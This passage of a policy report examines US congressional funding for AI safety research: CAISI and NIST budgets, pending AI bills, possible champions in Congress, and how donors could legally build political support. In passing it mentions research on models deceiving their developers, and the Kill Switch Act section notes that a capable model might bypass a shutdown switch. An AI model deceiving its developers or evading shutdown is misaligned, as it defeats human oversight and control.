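The $55 million floor seems to protect existing work from cuts without paying for much that is new. Congress directed the money to NIST's "ongoing" AI research and measurement, in the wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ, and the administration later put NIST's AI spending for 2026 at $56 million. The protection is still useful, since a hostile official could otherwise have moved the money to another subject.

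The large majorities for the 2026 law are almost no evidence that members of Congress support CAISI. Members were voting on a package of three appropriations bills. CAISI could receive at most $1 of every $7,800 in the commerce, justice and science bill alone, and many members who voted for the package may never have heard of CAISI.

The wording is better evidence, because somebody had to put CAISI's name into the final agreement. But Congress does not normally record who asked for a sentence of report language, so outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI has a committed supporter on the subcommittee or whether a staff member copied an earlier line.

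NIST's survival in 2026 is also hard to interpret. The Senate Appropriations Committee said its bill rejected a $150 million cut to NIST's research and standards work, and it listed AI beside carbon dioxide removal, quantum science and cybersecurity. Appropriators were defending a whole agency and the local projects in its budget. They might have allowed the White House to close CAISI alone.

### The June vote on a CAISI statute

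The House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's CAISI bill in June 2026. The bill's $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 would be twice the 2026 ceiling, but Obernolte said it was not enough for everything CAISI would have to do. He withdrew an amendment that would have raised the amount to $100 million a year, bringing the six-year total from $120 million to $600 million.

The withdrawal doesn't necessarily mean that support had weakened. Roll Call reported that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure and promised to work with the sponsors on it, but didn't want to endanger the bill. Obernolte expected to have a better estimate before the bill reached the House floor. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire, again because nobody knew the right number.

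Still, a recorded vote on the $100 million would have shown which members were willing to spend more on CAISI, while the unanimous vote showed only that none of them objected to a cheaper version. Another bill at the same meeting shows how a chairman can produce agreement. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the Republican majority had threatened to withdraw a bill on data centres if she offered an amendment about the centres' effects on nearby communities, and she did not offer it.

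The committee's members also had nothing to give up, because an authorisation takes no money from other programmes.

Obernolte has at least been persistent. He sponsored a similar bill in 2024, which the committee approved but Congress did not pass. The new bill will also lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, and its supporters would then have to introduce it again.

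### The unfinished 2027 budget

The House's bill for 2027 would give NIST $725 million for research and measurement, excluding local projects. That is $119 million less than in 2026 and $4 million less than the president requested, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. A year earlier, the House subcommittee had rejected the president's proposed cuts to NIST. Whoever defended the agency that year either had less influence over the 2027 bill or had other priorities.

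AI might escape the cut, because the administration wants to spend more on it. Suppose NIST raised its AI spending from $56 million to $73 million and took the full $73 million from the House's $725 million. Funding for its other research would fall by 17 per cent, from $788 million to $652 million. Scientists who work on building materials or atomic clocks would have good reason to resent the AI spending, and they have allies in Congress too.

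The House committee approved the bill by only 32 votes to 28, according to Traders Union's *House Appropriations Committee advances FY27 commerce, justice and science spending bill*. The House's 2026 bill also lacked bipartisan support at this stage, but negotiations with the Senate produced a version that nearly everyone could vote for. The House figure is therefore best read as an opening position.

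The Senate Appropriations Committee posted the Senate's version on November 12, along with four other bills. The text, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), is in the name of Jerry Moran, the subcommittee's chair, and is labeled a draft for the committee's use. The senators had not yet voted on it.

Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* puts NIST's total at $1.1 billion. The 2026 total was $1.85 billion, but that included $663 million for local projects. If the new total excludes such projects, the Senate would cut the rest of NIST's budget by around 7 per cent, roughly half the House's percentage cut to research.

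The Republicans' summary lists AI among several advanced fields and gives no figure for CAISI. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* opens with similar general support for AI, quantum science and weather research. Such statements do not oblige NIST to spend anything on AI safety. A final agreement that directs "no less than" a stated sum to CAISI would be much stronger evidence of a champion.

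A funding floor also has to be enforced. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, the Senate complained in its report language that the administration did not comply with earlier limits on cutting NSF's research directorates. Advocates should therefore check what an agency has spent as well as what Congress told it to spend.

If Congress extends the stopgap funding bill that expires on December 11, CAISI will probably continue at about its 2026 level, and nobody will have to decide whether it deserves more. Negotiators are also handling larger requests, including one from the White House for $50.1 billion to modernise air traffic control. An extension into January would let the newly elected Congress finish the full-year bill.

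### Testing and regulation are not research grants

A legislator can be a committed champion of AI safety and still do nothing for AI safety research. For example, a law that forces companies to publish safety plans may be valuable, but it doesn't fund the safety work of CAISI or NSF. CAISI mainly tests AI models and develops ways to measure them, while NSF pays outside scientists to study problems such as why a model deceives its developers.

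The three serious proposals on advanced AI in late 2026 are mostly about regulation.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main provisions | Money for research grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised in November | Lori Trahan | Evaluations of advanced models, without binding federal safety standards | None announced |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before a company can release an advanced model | None announced |
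| SAFE AI Act | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, safety standards and liability for harm | None announced |

The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), covers incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers, but no research programme. Hashim and colleagues' comparison of all three proposals also includes no research grants.

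These proposals could still affect research, and the SAFE AI Act would affect it most. The act would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight. CAISI would need reliable ways to measure both, which would give it a reason to ask for research funding.

The new duties could also use up CAISI's budget. If it placed ten evaluators in each of six companies, at $250,000 a person, it would spend $15 million a year. That is more than its 2026 ceiling of $10 million and three-quarters of the $20 million in Obernolte's bill. Without a larger appropriation, CAISI would have to stop most of its other work to pay for inspections.

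Most other AI safety bills have the same gap. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable model could not bypass such a switch, so the requirement depends on research that the bill leaves others to fund.

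A few bills do support research. Besides the bill for the national AI computing resource, the House science committee in June approved bills supporting NSF training for people who build trustworthy AI and NIST research on how to tell where digital content came from. But the clearest sum for university research is still the $3 million in Balint's chatbot bill, and none of these bills reserves money for academic research on loss of control.

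That could change fairly easily. Beyer said in November that the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were still seeking advice on its text. Researchers could propose a section that authorises grants for the measurements the bill's safety standards would need. Appropriators would still have to provide the money, but the sponsors would then have a reason to ask them for it.

### Possible champions in Congress

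No current member of Congress clearly meets all four tests of a full champion, but several meet some of them.

| Legislator | Record on money for CAISI | Power over the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte, California Republican | Sponsored bills to authorise it in 2024 and 2026, and proposed $100 million a year | Not an appropriator |
| Scott Franklin, Florida Republican | Said he was seeking more money for 2027 | Sits on House Appropriations |
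| Lori Trahan, Massachusetts Democrat | Co-wrote the June draft that would have authorised $100 million a year | Not an appropriator |
| Martin Heinrich, New Mexico Democrat, and Mike Rounds, South Dakota Republican | Joined the 2024 request | Both sit on Senate Appropriations |
| Chuck Schumer, New York Democrat, and Todd Young, Indiana Republican | Joined the 2024 request | Neither is an appropriator |
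| Jerry Moran, Kansas Republican | Led the Senate subcommittee when Congress set CAISI's 2026 ceiling | Chairs it until January |
| Chris Van Hollen, Maryland Democrat | Helped to negotiate the same law | Senior Democrat on that subcommittee |

Obernolte has the best record of asking for funding. Franklin is his most useful ally because he can raise the subject inside the Appropriations Committee. Heinrich and Rounds could do the same in the Senate if they renewed their 2024 request.

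Van Hollen may have the most durable motive. NIST's main campus is in Gaithersburg, Maryland, so thousands of his voters have some connection with the agency, and his successor would represent them too. But local interest in NIST doesn't guarantee interest in CAISI. The headline summary in his office's *Van Hollen Statement on Senate Passage of Commerce, Justice, Science* highlighted the FBI's headquarters, a NASA centre and the weather agency, but not NIST.

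Other members of Congress are interested in AI safety but have not yet asked for research money. Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts and companies, many of them in California. The state's universities would win some of the grants, so he has a local reason to add research funding to his bill.

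Bipartisan support can disappear quickly. *Congress moves at tech pace* lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors of the FRONTIER Act as of July. By December, Obernolte had still not joined Trahan's revision, though the two were talking. Momentum in the Senate was even shorter-lived. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Senate talks on a bipartisan bill later stalled.

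### Who will hold the money in January

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, so every Republican chair named here will lose the post. The senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund NIST and NSF, Van Hollen in the Senate and Grace Meng of New York in the House, would normally take over. Neither has made AI safety research a leading cause. Obernolte would need a Democratic chair to schedule his CAISI bill, and Franklin would be requesting money as a member of the minority.

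Few of the senators in the table are leaving. Only Rounds's seat was on the ballot in 2026, since the terms of Schumer, Young, Moran and Van Hollen run until January 2029 and Heinrich's runs until 2031. The clearest departure is Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat who chaired the Senate subcommittee when Congress first funded the institute and who did not run again. Van Hollen had already succeeded her as the subcommittee's senior Democrat, but he has yet to show that he will fight for CAISI.

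The change of control in Congress will show more clearly whether CAISI has lasting support. If the new chairs raise the cap on its funding or turn it into a minimum, that support will have survived a change of party in Congress as well as in the White House. Researchers should meet Van Hollen and Meng to request one of these changes before the 2028 budget process begins, and ask Rounds or Franklin to make the same request as Republicans.

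The scores below are for NIST's AI work and CAISI, which have the strongest record. Academic grants for AI safety research would score much worse, because the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program lapsed and no member of Congress is known to have asked to revive it.

| Sign | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The same members ask every year | Partly met | Obernolte sponsored CAISI bills in 2024 and 2026, but the four senators do not appear to have repeated their joint request |
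| A supporter sits on the appropriations subcommittee | Partly met | Franklin, Heinrich and Rounds sit on the full committees, while the subcommittees' leaders have not made CAISI a priority |
| Both parties support it | Met | Two senators from each party made the 2024 request, and the House science committee was unanimous in 2026 |
| Congress provides most of what supporters requested | Partly met | It agreed to $10 million in 2024 but not to the $47.7 million increase for 2025 |
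| The money has a floor | Partly met | NIST's AI work has a $55 million floor, but CAISI has only a $10 million ceiling |
| It survives a hostile budget | Partly met | Congress refused to cut NIST in 2026, but it was protecting the whole agency |
| It has a statute | Unmet | The CAISI bill has passed only a committee and may lapse in January |
| New champions replace those who leave | Partly met | Van Hollen has taken Shaheen's place on the subcommittee but has not yet led a request for CAISI |
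| A member accepts a cost | Unmet | Trahan faced hostile advertising over state AI laws, and Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment without a vote |

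## What philanthropy can do to build a constituency

AI safety donors have far more money than CAISI, and a small part of it could pay for the political support the research lacks: organised users, grantees in more states, and people who ask appropriators for a specific sum every spring. American tax law limits how donors can do this, and some past attempts have provoked opposition.

### What the law allows

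A private foundation usually gets its money from one person, family or company. A public charity, such as a university or a scientific society, has broader financial support. A social welfare organisation, or 501(c)(4), promotes a cause and can be openly political. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) explains the rules to Congress. The last column of the table gives examples of what a donor might fund.

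| Organisation | Lobbying | Elections | Does the public learn who the donors are? | What $1 million could buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | A 20% tax on any lobbying, and a further 100% if the foundation does not correct it | Prohibited | Yes | Research posts at a university in Kansas |
| Public charity | Allowed within limits | Prohibited | No | Two policy staff at a scientific society for more than two years |
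| Social welfare organisation | Unlimited, if it serves the organisation's purpose | Allowed, if this is not its main activity | No | A few lobbyists for a year |

A US public charity can opt for a dollar limit on its lobbying that rises with its budget, to a maximum of $1 million a year, according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. A charity with a $3 million annual budget could spend up to $300,000 on lobbying, including up to $75,000 on urging the public to contact legislators. Chung cites a 2012 estimate that fewer than 2 per cent of eligible charities had chosen this option. The others must not let lobbying become a "substantial" part of their work, a term no law defines exactly.

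The tax on foundations makes direct lobbying impractical, but it leaves them a lot of room:

- A foundation can give a charity general support, and the charity can spend some of it on lobbying as long as the foundation did not earmark it for that.
- It can pay for the rest of a project that includes lobbying. If a society plans a $1 million project with $150,000 of lobbying, the foundation can give up to $850,000 under the rule in the IRS's *Specific project grants*.
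- It can discuss broad problems with legislators. *Private Foundations and Policymaking* explains that a message to an official counts as lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. A foundation could tell Senator Moran's staff that few scientists in Kansas study AI safety, but it could not ask them to put $20 million in the bill.
- It can try to influence decisions that belong to the executive branch, according to the law firm Adler & Colvin. Asking NSF to issue another call for safety proposals should therefore be legal.

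Foundations can also publish nonpartisan analysis, even if it recommends a law. The IRS gives the example of a foundation that studies pesticides. If its report covers only their dangers and supports a ban, the foundation has to pay the tax. If the report also covers the costs of a ban and the alternatives, it can still conclude that legislators should act promptly. A foundation could publish a study that recommends a $20 million AI safety programme if it gives readers enough facts to form their own opinion. It could not send the study only to people who already supported the programme.

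Donors who want to lobby freely can give their own money to a 501(c)(4), but they can't deduct the gift from their taxes. These groups can also campaign in elections, though the limit on how much is unclear. The law firm Steptoe reports that the IRS once suggested a limit of half a group's activity, and that in September 2025 a federal court found the agency's standard unconstitutionally vague. Steptoe also relays a report that the Trump administration wanted to use tax investigators against left-leaning groups and Democratic donors. A donor with known party ties is therefore likely to face close scrutiny.

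### University centres and society staff

A donor can fund people who will later defend a field. The Whitaker Foundation did this for biomedical engineering between 1975 and 2006, spending more than $700 million and helping to start about 30 university programmes. In 2000 Congress created an NIH institute for biomedical imaging and bioengineering. Radiologists had led the campaign for it, so the foundation deserves only part of the credit, but many of the engineers who joined them worked in departments that Whitaker had supported. Whitaker spent far more, over a much longer period, than most donors would consider.

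Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has mostly paid for expertise close to the government. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The centre's researchers have advised officials, and some have become officials. But a site in a state such as Kansas or Maine would be better politically, because Washington, D.C., where the centre is, has no senators and no voting member of the House.

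The main danger is that a new centre will close when its grant ends. A donor could ask the university to promise to take over the salaries after five years, and choose another university if it refuses.

Staff at a professional society cost much less. Two people to organise visits and joint letters might cost $400,000 a year with overheads. Members may complain that a donor has bought the society's agenda. The donor should therefore pay for the posts and let the members choose what to request.

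### Fellowships and the backlash of 2023

A congressional fellowship pays an expert to work in a legislator's office, usually for a year or two. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and other societies have run fellowships since 1973. Offices get free expertise, and occasionally a fellow becomes a legislator. The physicist Rush Holt was a fellow in the early 1980s and later spent 16 years in the House.

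In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service's fellowships. Horizon placed specialists in AI and biosecurity in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023 Politico described the fellows as part of a billionaire-backed network. Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw attention to distant catastrophes and encourage licensing rules that favoured the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in one of those companies, Anthropic. Horizon replied that it did not tell fellows which policies to support.

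Politico showed who had paid for the fellows but did not show that any of them had changed a bill at a donor's request. Still, a legislator who relies on a fellow's advice may not want to explain the arrangement to a reporter. Using a respected intermediary does not solve the problem either. That December, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies had helped pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the AAAS.

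The same month, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about its plans to fund AI safety research. They worried that NIST would choose recipients without a proper competition. They also complained that the field's findings were often self-referential and had not faced enough expert criticism. The letter did not name a recipient, but press reports identified it as RAND, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

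The letter is the more serious warning, because its signatories supported NIST and led the committee that writes its authorisations. They complained partly about scientific quality, which a donor can help address. If one foundation pays for the research, the conferences where researchers discuss it and the think tank that recommends it to government, outsiders have good reason to wonder whether anyone independent has checked it. Open competitions and reviewers from other fields would help.

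Congress still agreed to the AI Safety Institute's first $10 million three months after the controversy, and Horizon has continued to place fellows. The harm the controversy did is harder to measure, because nobody can count the legislators who decided not to get involved.

### Matching grants and demonstrations

A matching grant gives an official a reason to start a programme, because the agency gets more research for its money. Open Philanthropy's match helped start Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but that programme soon lapsed. The Kavli Foundation's workshops, by contrast, helped start a programme that has lasted.

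A better match would require the agency to pay a growing share. Suppose a donor gives $1.5 million a year for four years, and the agency agrees to add $1.5 million in the first year, then $3 million, $4.5 million and $6 million. By the fourth year, the agency is running a $7.5 million programme, and the donor's share has fallen from a half to a fifth. If the agency misses a payment, the donor learns early that the programme has no real support. An agency can promise future money only on the condition that Congress provides it, so the agreement would have to allow for a stopgap budget.

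Demonstrations are cheaper and can make an abstract danger visible. In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy brought AI researchers to a House office building to show legislators and their staff what the technology could do. Fourteen university teams took part, and Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, toured the exhibits for half an hour. One congressional aide reportedly called a demonstration "terrifying".

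An appropriator can be frightened and still not know what to fund, however. A more useful demonstration might show a researcher finding a dangerous flaw in a system that a local hospital wants to buy. Someone from the hospital could then explain why it needs more such tests, and a lobbyist could follow up with a specific request.

### The Center for AI Policy runs out of money

The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4) that mainly campaigned for compulsory safety audits of advanced AI models. In two years its staff held 406 meetings with congressional aides. Three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, though none of those bills became law.

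In May 2025 the group announced that it had about $150,000 left and might have to close within a month. It needed at least $1.6 million a year for a staff of ten. In 2024 donors had sometimes promised six-figure sums after a half-hour call, but Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and several others had since turned the group down. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported soon afterwards that the group had shut down for lack of funding.

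The group's director said none of these funders had given him a specific criticism. A former colleague later blamed hiring mistakes and internal disagreements as well as donors' caution about advocacy. Donors have some reason for caution, since a clumsy advocate can turn an issue into a partisan fight. But legislative staff learn to trust people over several years, and much of that trust disappears when a group closes. Donors who doubt a group should probably turn it down at the start rather than fund it for two years while it gets to know staff and then withdraw.

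The group supported larger budgets for NIST and the national AI computing resource, but research money was not its priority, and it left most of that work to others because it thought it could do little to hurry Congress. It was the only listed supporter of a 2024 bill to spend $5 million on ways to check who buys synthetic DNA. If a modest safety bill can attract only one listed supporter, a donor could make a noticeable difference by paying one person to find and defend such bills.

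### New York's 12th district

The largest political spending on AI has gone to elections. In 2026 two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wanted light rules, while Public First wanted stronger safeguards. Leading the Future received money from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

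Public First's donors included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated non-profit but barred it from spending the money on elections.

Their biggest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

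Bores lost, but Leading the Future gained little. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, Gizmodo reported. No one can say how much the AI money affected the result either, because Lasher was the retiring congressman's chosen successor and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

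The AI networks did no better in the general election. Stan reports that Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats over the whole campaign.

Donors should also be wary of the win rates that super PACs advertise. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) examined Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that the AI networks modelled themselves on. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

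For research funding, the primary was a very poor use of money. Public First spent one and a half times CAISI's 2026 ceiling on a candidate who, as a first-term member, would have had little say over NIST's budget. The fight may also have put off other potential champions. Leicht writes that congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a position on AI. By contrast, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) suggests the result is unlikely to deter future candidates from supporting AI safety.

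### Many groups or one strategy?

In July 2026 Leicht argued that donors should build many independent AI safety groups before employees of AI companies become rich from share sales. At present, he wrote, only a few organisations in Washington could absorb their money. His argument has four main parts:

- Opponents can easily attack a cause that consists of a few groups with similar donors. They can also cancel out its spending with a fraction of the money.
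- Politicians need allies they can afford to be seen with. A Republican who worries about China and a left-wing critic of technology companies will not trust the same group.
- Nobody knows which safety policy is best, so putting all the money behind one strategy is a gamble.
- The first money a group spends can persuade politicians to care about an issue. Later money tends to go into elections, where results are much harder to buy.

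He wants existing foundations to find founders, test messages and recruit experienced political staff now, and to accept that they will not control those people's tactics.

Proponents of concentration argue that donors should support the coalition that already exists, because a majority needs a stable coalition. They expect Democrats to lead on AI regulation and think Democrats cannot pass anything that unions and child-safety groups oppose. Leicht takes this argument seriously but thinks it overrates what additional political money can achieve.

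Small groups also have fixed costs. If a donor divided $4 million a year among ten groups, each would get $400,000, a quarter of what the Center for AI Policy said it needed to survive. The groups could also give appropriators ten different figures, and the particle physicists' experience suggests that legislators prefer a single figure.

For research budgets, donors can combine the two approaches. A hospital association, a veterans' group and a university could each give their own reasons for wanting AI safety research, but ask for the same funding line in the same bill. Most of these organisations already exist, so the donor would not have to pay for ten new offices. But Leicht's proposal requires them to have independent funding as well as separate names. If they all relied on Coefficient Giving for their AI work, opponents would still see one donor.

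### Helping people organise or manufacturing support

Paying groups to ask for public money raises a democratic objection. Rich people already have more influence than other voters, and they would be using it to direct taxes towards a cause they chose. If they own shares in AI companies, they may also gain from the result. Leicht admits that his plan may look undemocratic and elitist, and replies that the money is coming anyway. That may be a good reason to prepare for the money, but it doesn't justify any particular way of spending it.

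Many legitimate groups could not have started without a patron. When the political scientist Jack Walker surveyed American interest groups in 1980, nearly nine in ten citizens' groups said they had received outside money to get started. People with a small stake in an issue rarely organise by themselves, as Olson's theory predicts, so a ban on patrons would leave politics to industries and professions. Mary Lasker's campaign for medical research also depended on private wealth, even though millions of people wanted cures.

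The difference lies in whether the donor is helping people to pursue an interest they already have. Five questions can help to tell:

1. Did the group's members want this before anyone offered them money?
2. Do they contribute anything themselves, such as dues or time?
3. Can the group disagree with its donor in public and keep its grant?
4. Do its members, and the legislators it meets, know who pays?
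5. Would it keep making the request if the grant ended?

Suppose a donor pays a hospital association to hire an analyst, because its members cannot tell which AI systems are reliable. The association has existed for decades, its members pay dues, and they will still need reliable systems when the grant ends. If the donor instead creates a group called "Patients for Safe AI" that has a director and a website but no patients as members, the group fails at least the first two tests. A group that fails only the last test may simply be new. Secrecy is harder to excuse, because a group that asks for public money should publish its donors' names, even though the law lets a 501(c)(4) keep them from the public.

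### A plan for $20 million over five years

Suppose a donor has $20 million and wants Congress to fund academic AI safety research every year. The plan below starts slowly because the donor needs to find out whether anyone else wants the research.

| Use of the money | Year 1 | Years 2–3 | Years 4–5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops and a nonpartisan study of costs and alternatives | $1.0m | $0.5m | – | $1.5m |
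| Two staff at a professional society | $0.4m | $0.8m | $0.8m | $2.0m |
| Research teams at four universities in different states | – | $4.0m | $2.0m | $6.0m |
| Matching grants with an agency | – | $3.0m | $3.0m | $6.0m |
| Congressional fellowships run by a scientific society | $0.2m | $0.6m | $0.6m | $1.4m |
| Lobbying by an existing 501(c)(4) | $0.3m | $0.9m | $0.9m | $2.1m |
| Independent evaluation and a reserve | $0.1m | $0.2m | $0.7m | $1.0m |
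| Total | $2.0m | $10.0m | $8.0m | $20.0m |

The donor would personally provide the lobbying money, and a foundation could provide the rest. The plan includes no money for elections. The society would choose the fellows without consulting the donor and publicly disclose who funded them.

In the first year, researchers would agree on a short list of problems, with hospitals, banks and agency officials present. The donor should go on to the second stage only if at least two organisations outside the field say in writing that they would use the results, and an agency agrees to the rising match. During that stage, the lobbyists would ask one Republican and one Democratic appropriator to request a specific sum with a minimum. The donor should go on to the final stage only if the agency has paid its share and at least one of those appropriators has made the request.

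Several signs should stop or change the plan:

- Only the donor's own grantees will sign the budget request. The donor should stop the lobbying, because the constituency does not exist.
- The agency cuts its other safety research by as much as the donor adds. The match is then replacing public money, and the donor should end it.
- By the end of the third year, all the support comes from one party. The donor should pause the lobbying until someone trusted by the other party is willing to lead it.
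- Reporters or legislators start asking more about the donor than about the research. The donor should suspend the fellowships, publish every grant and look for other funders before continuing.
- The universities refuse to take over any salaries. The donor should not open more centres.

If the plan stops after the third year, the donor will still have $8 million. That would pay for 16 research grants of $500,000 each, which would be useful even if Congress never funded another.
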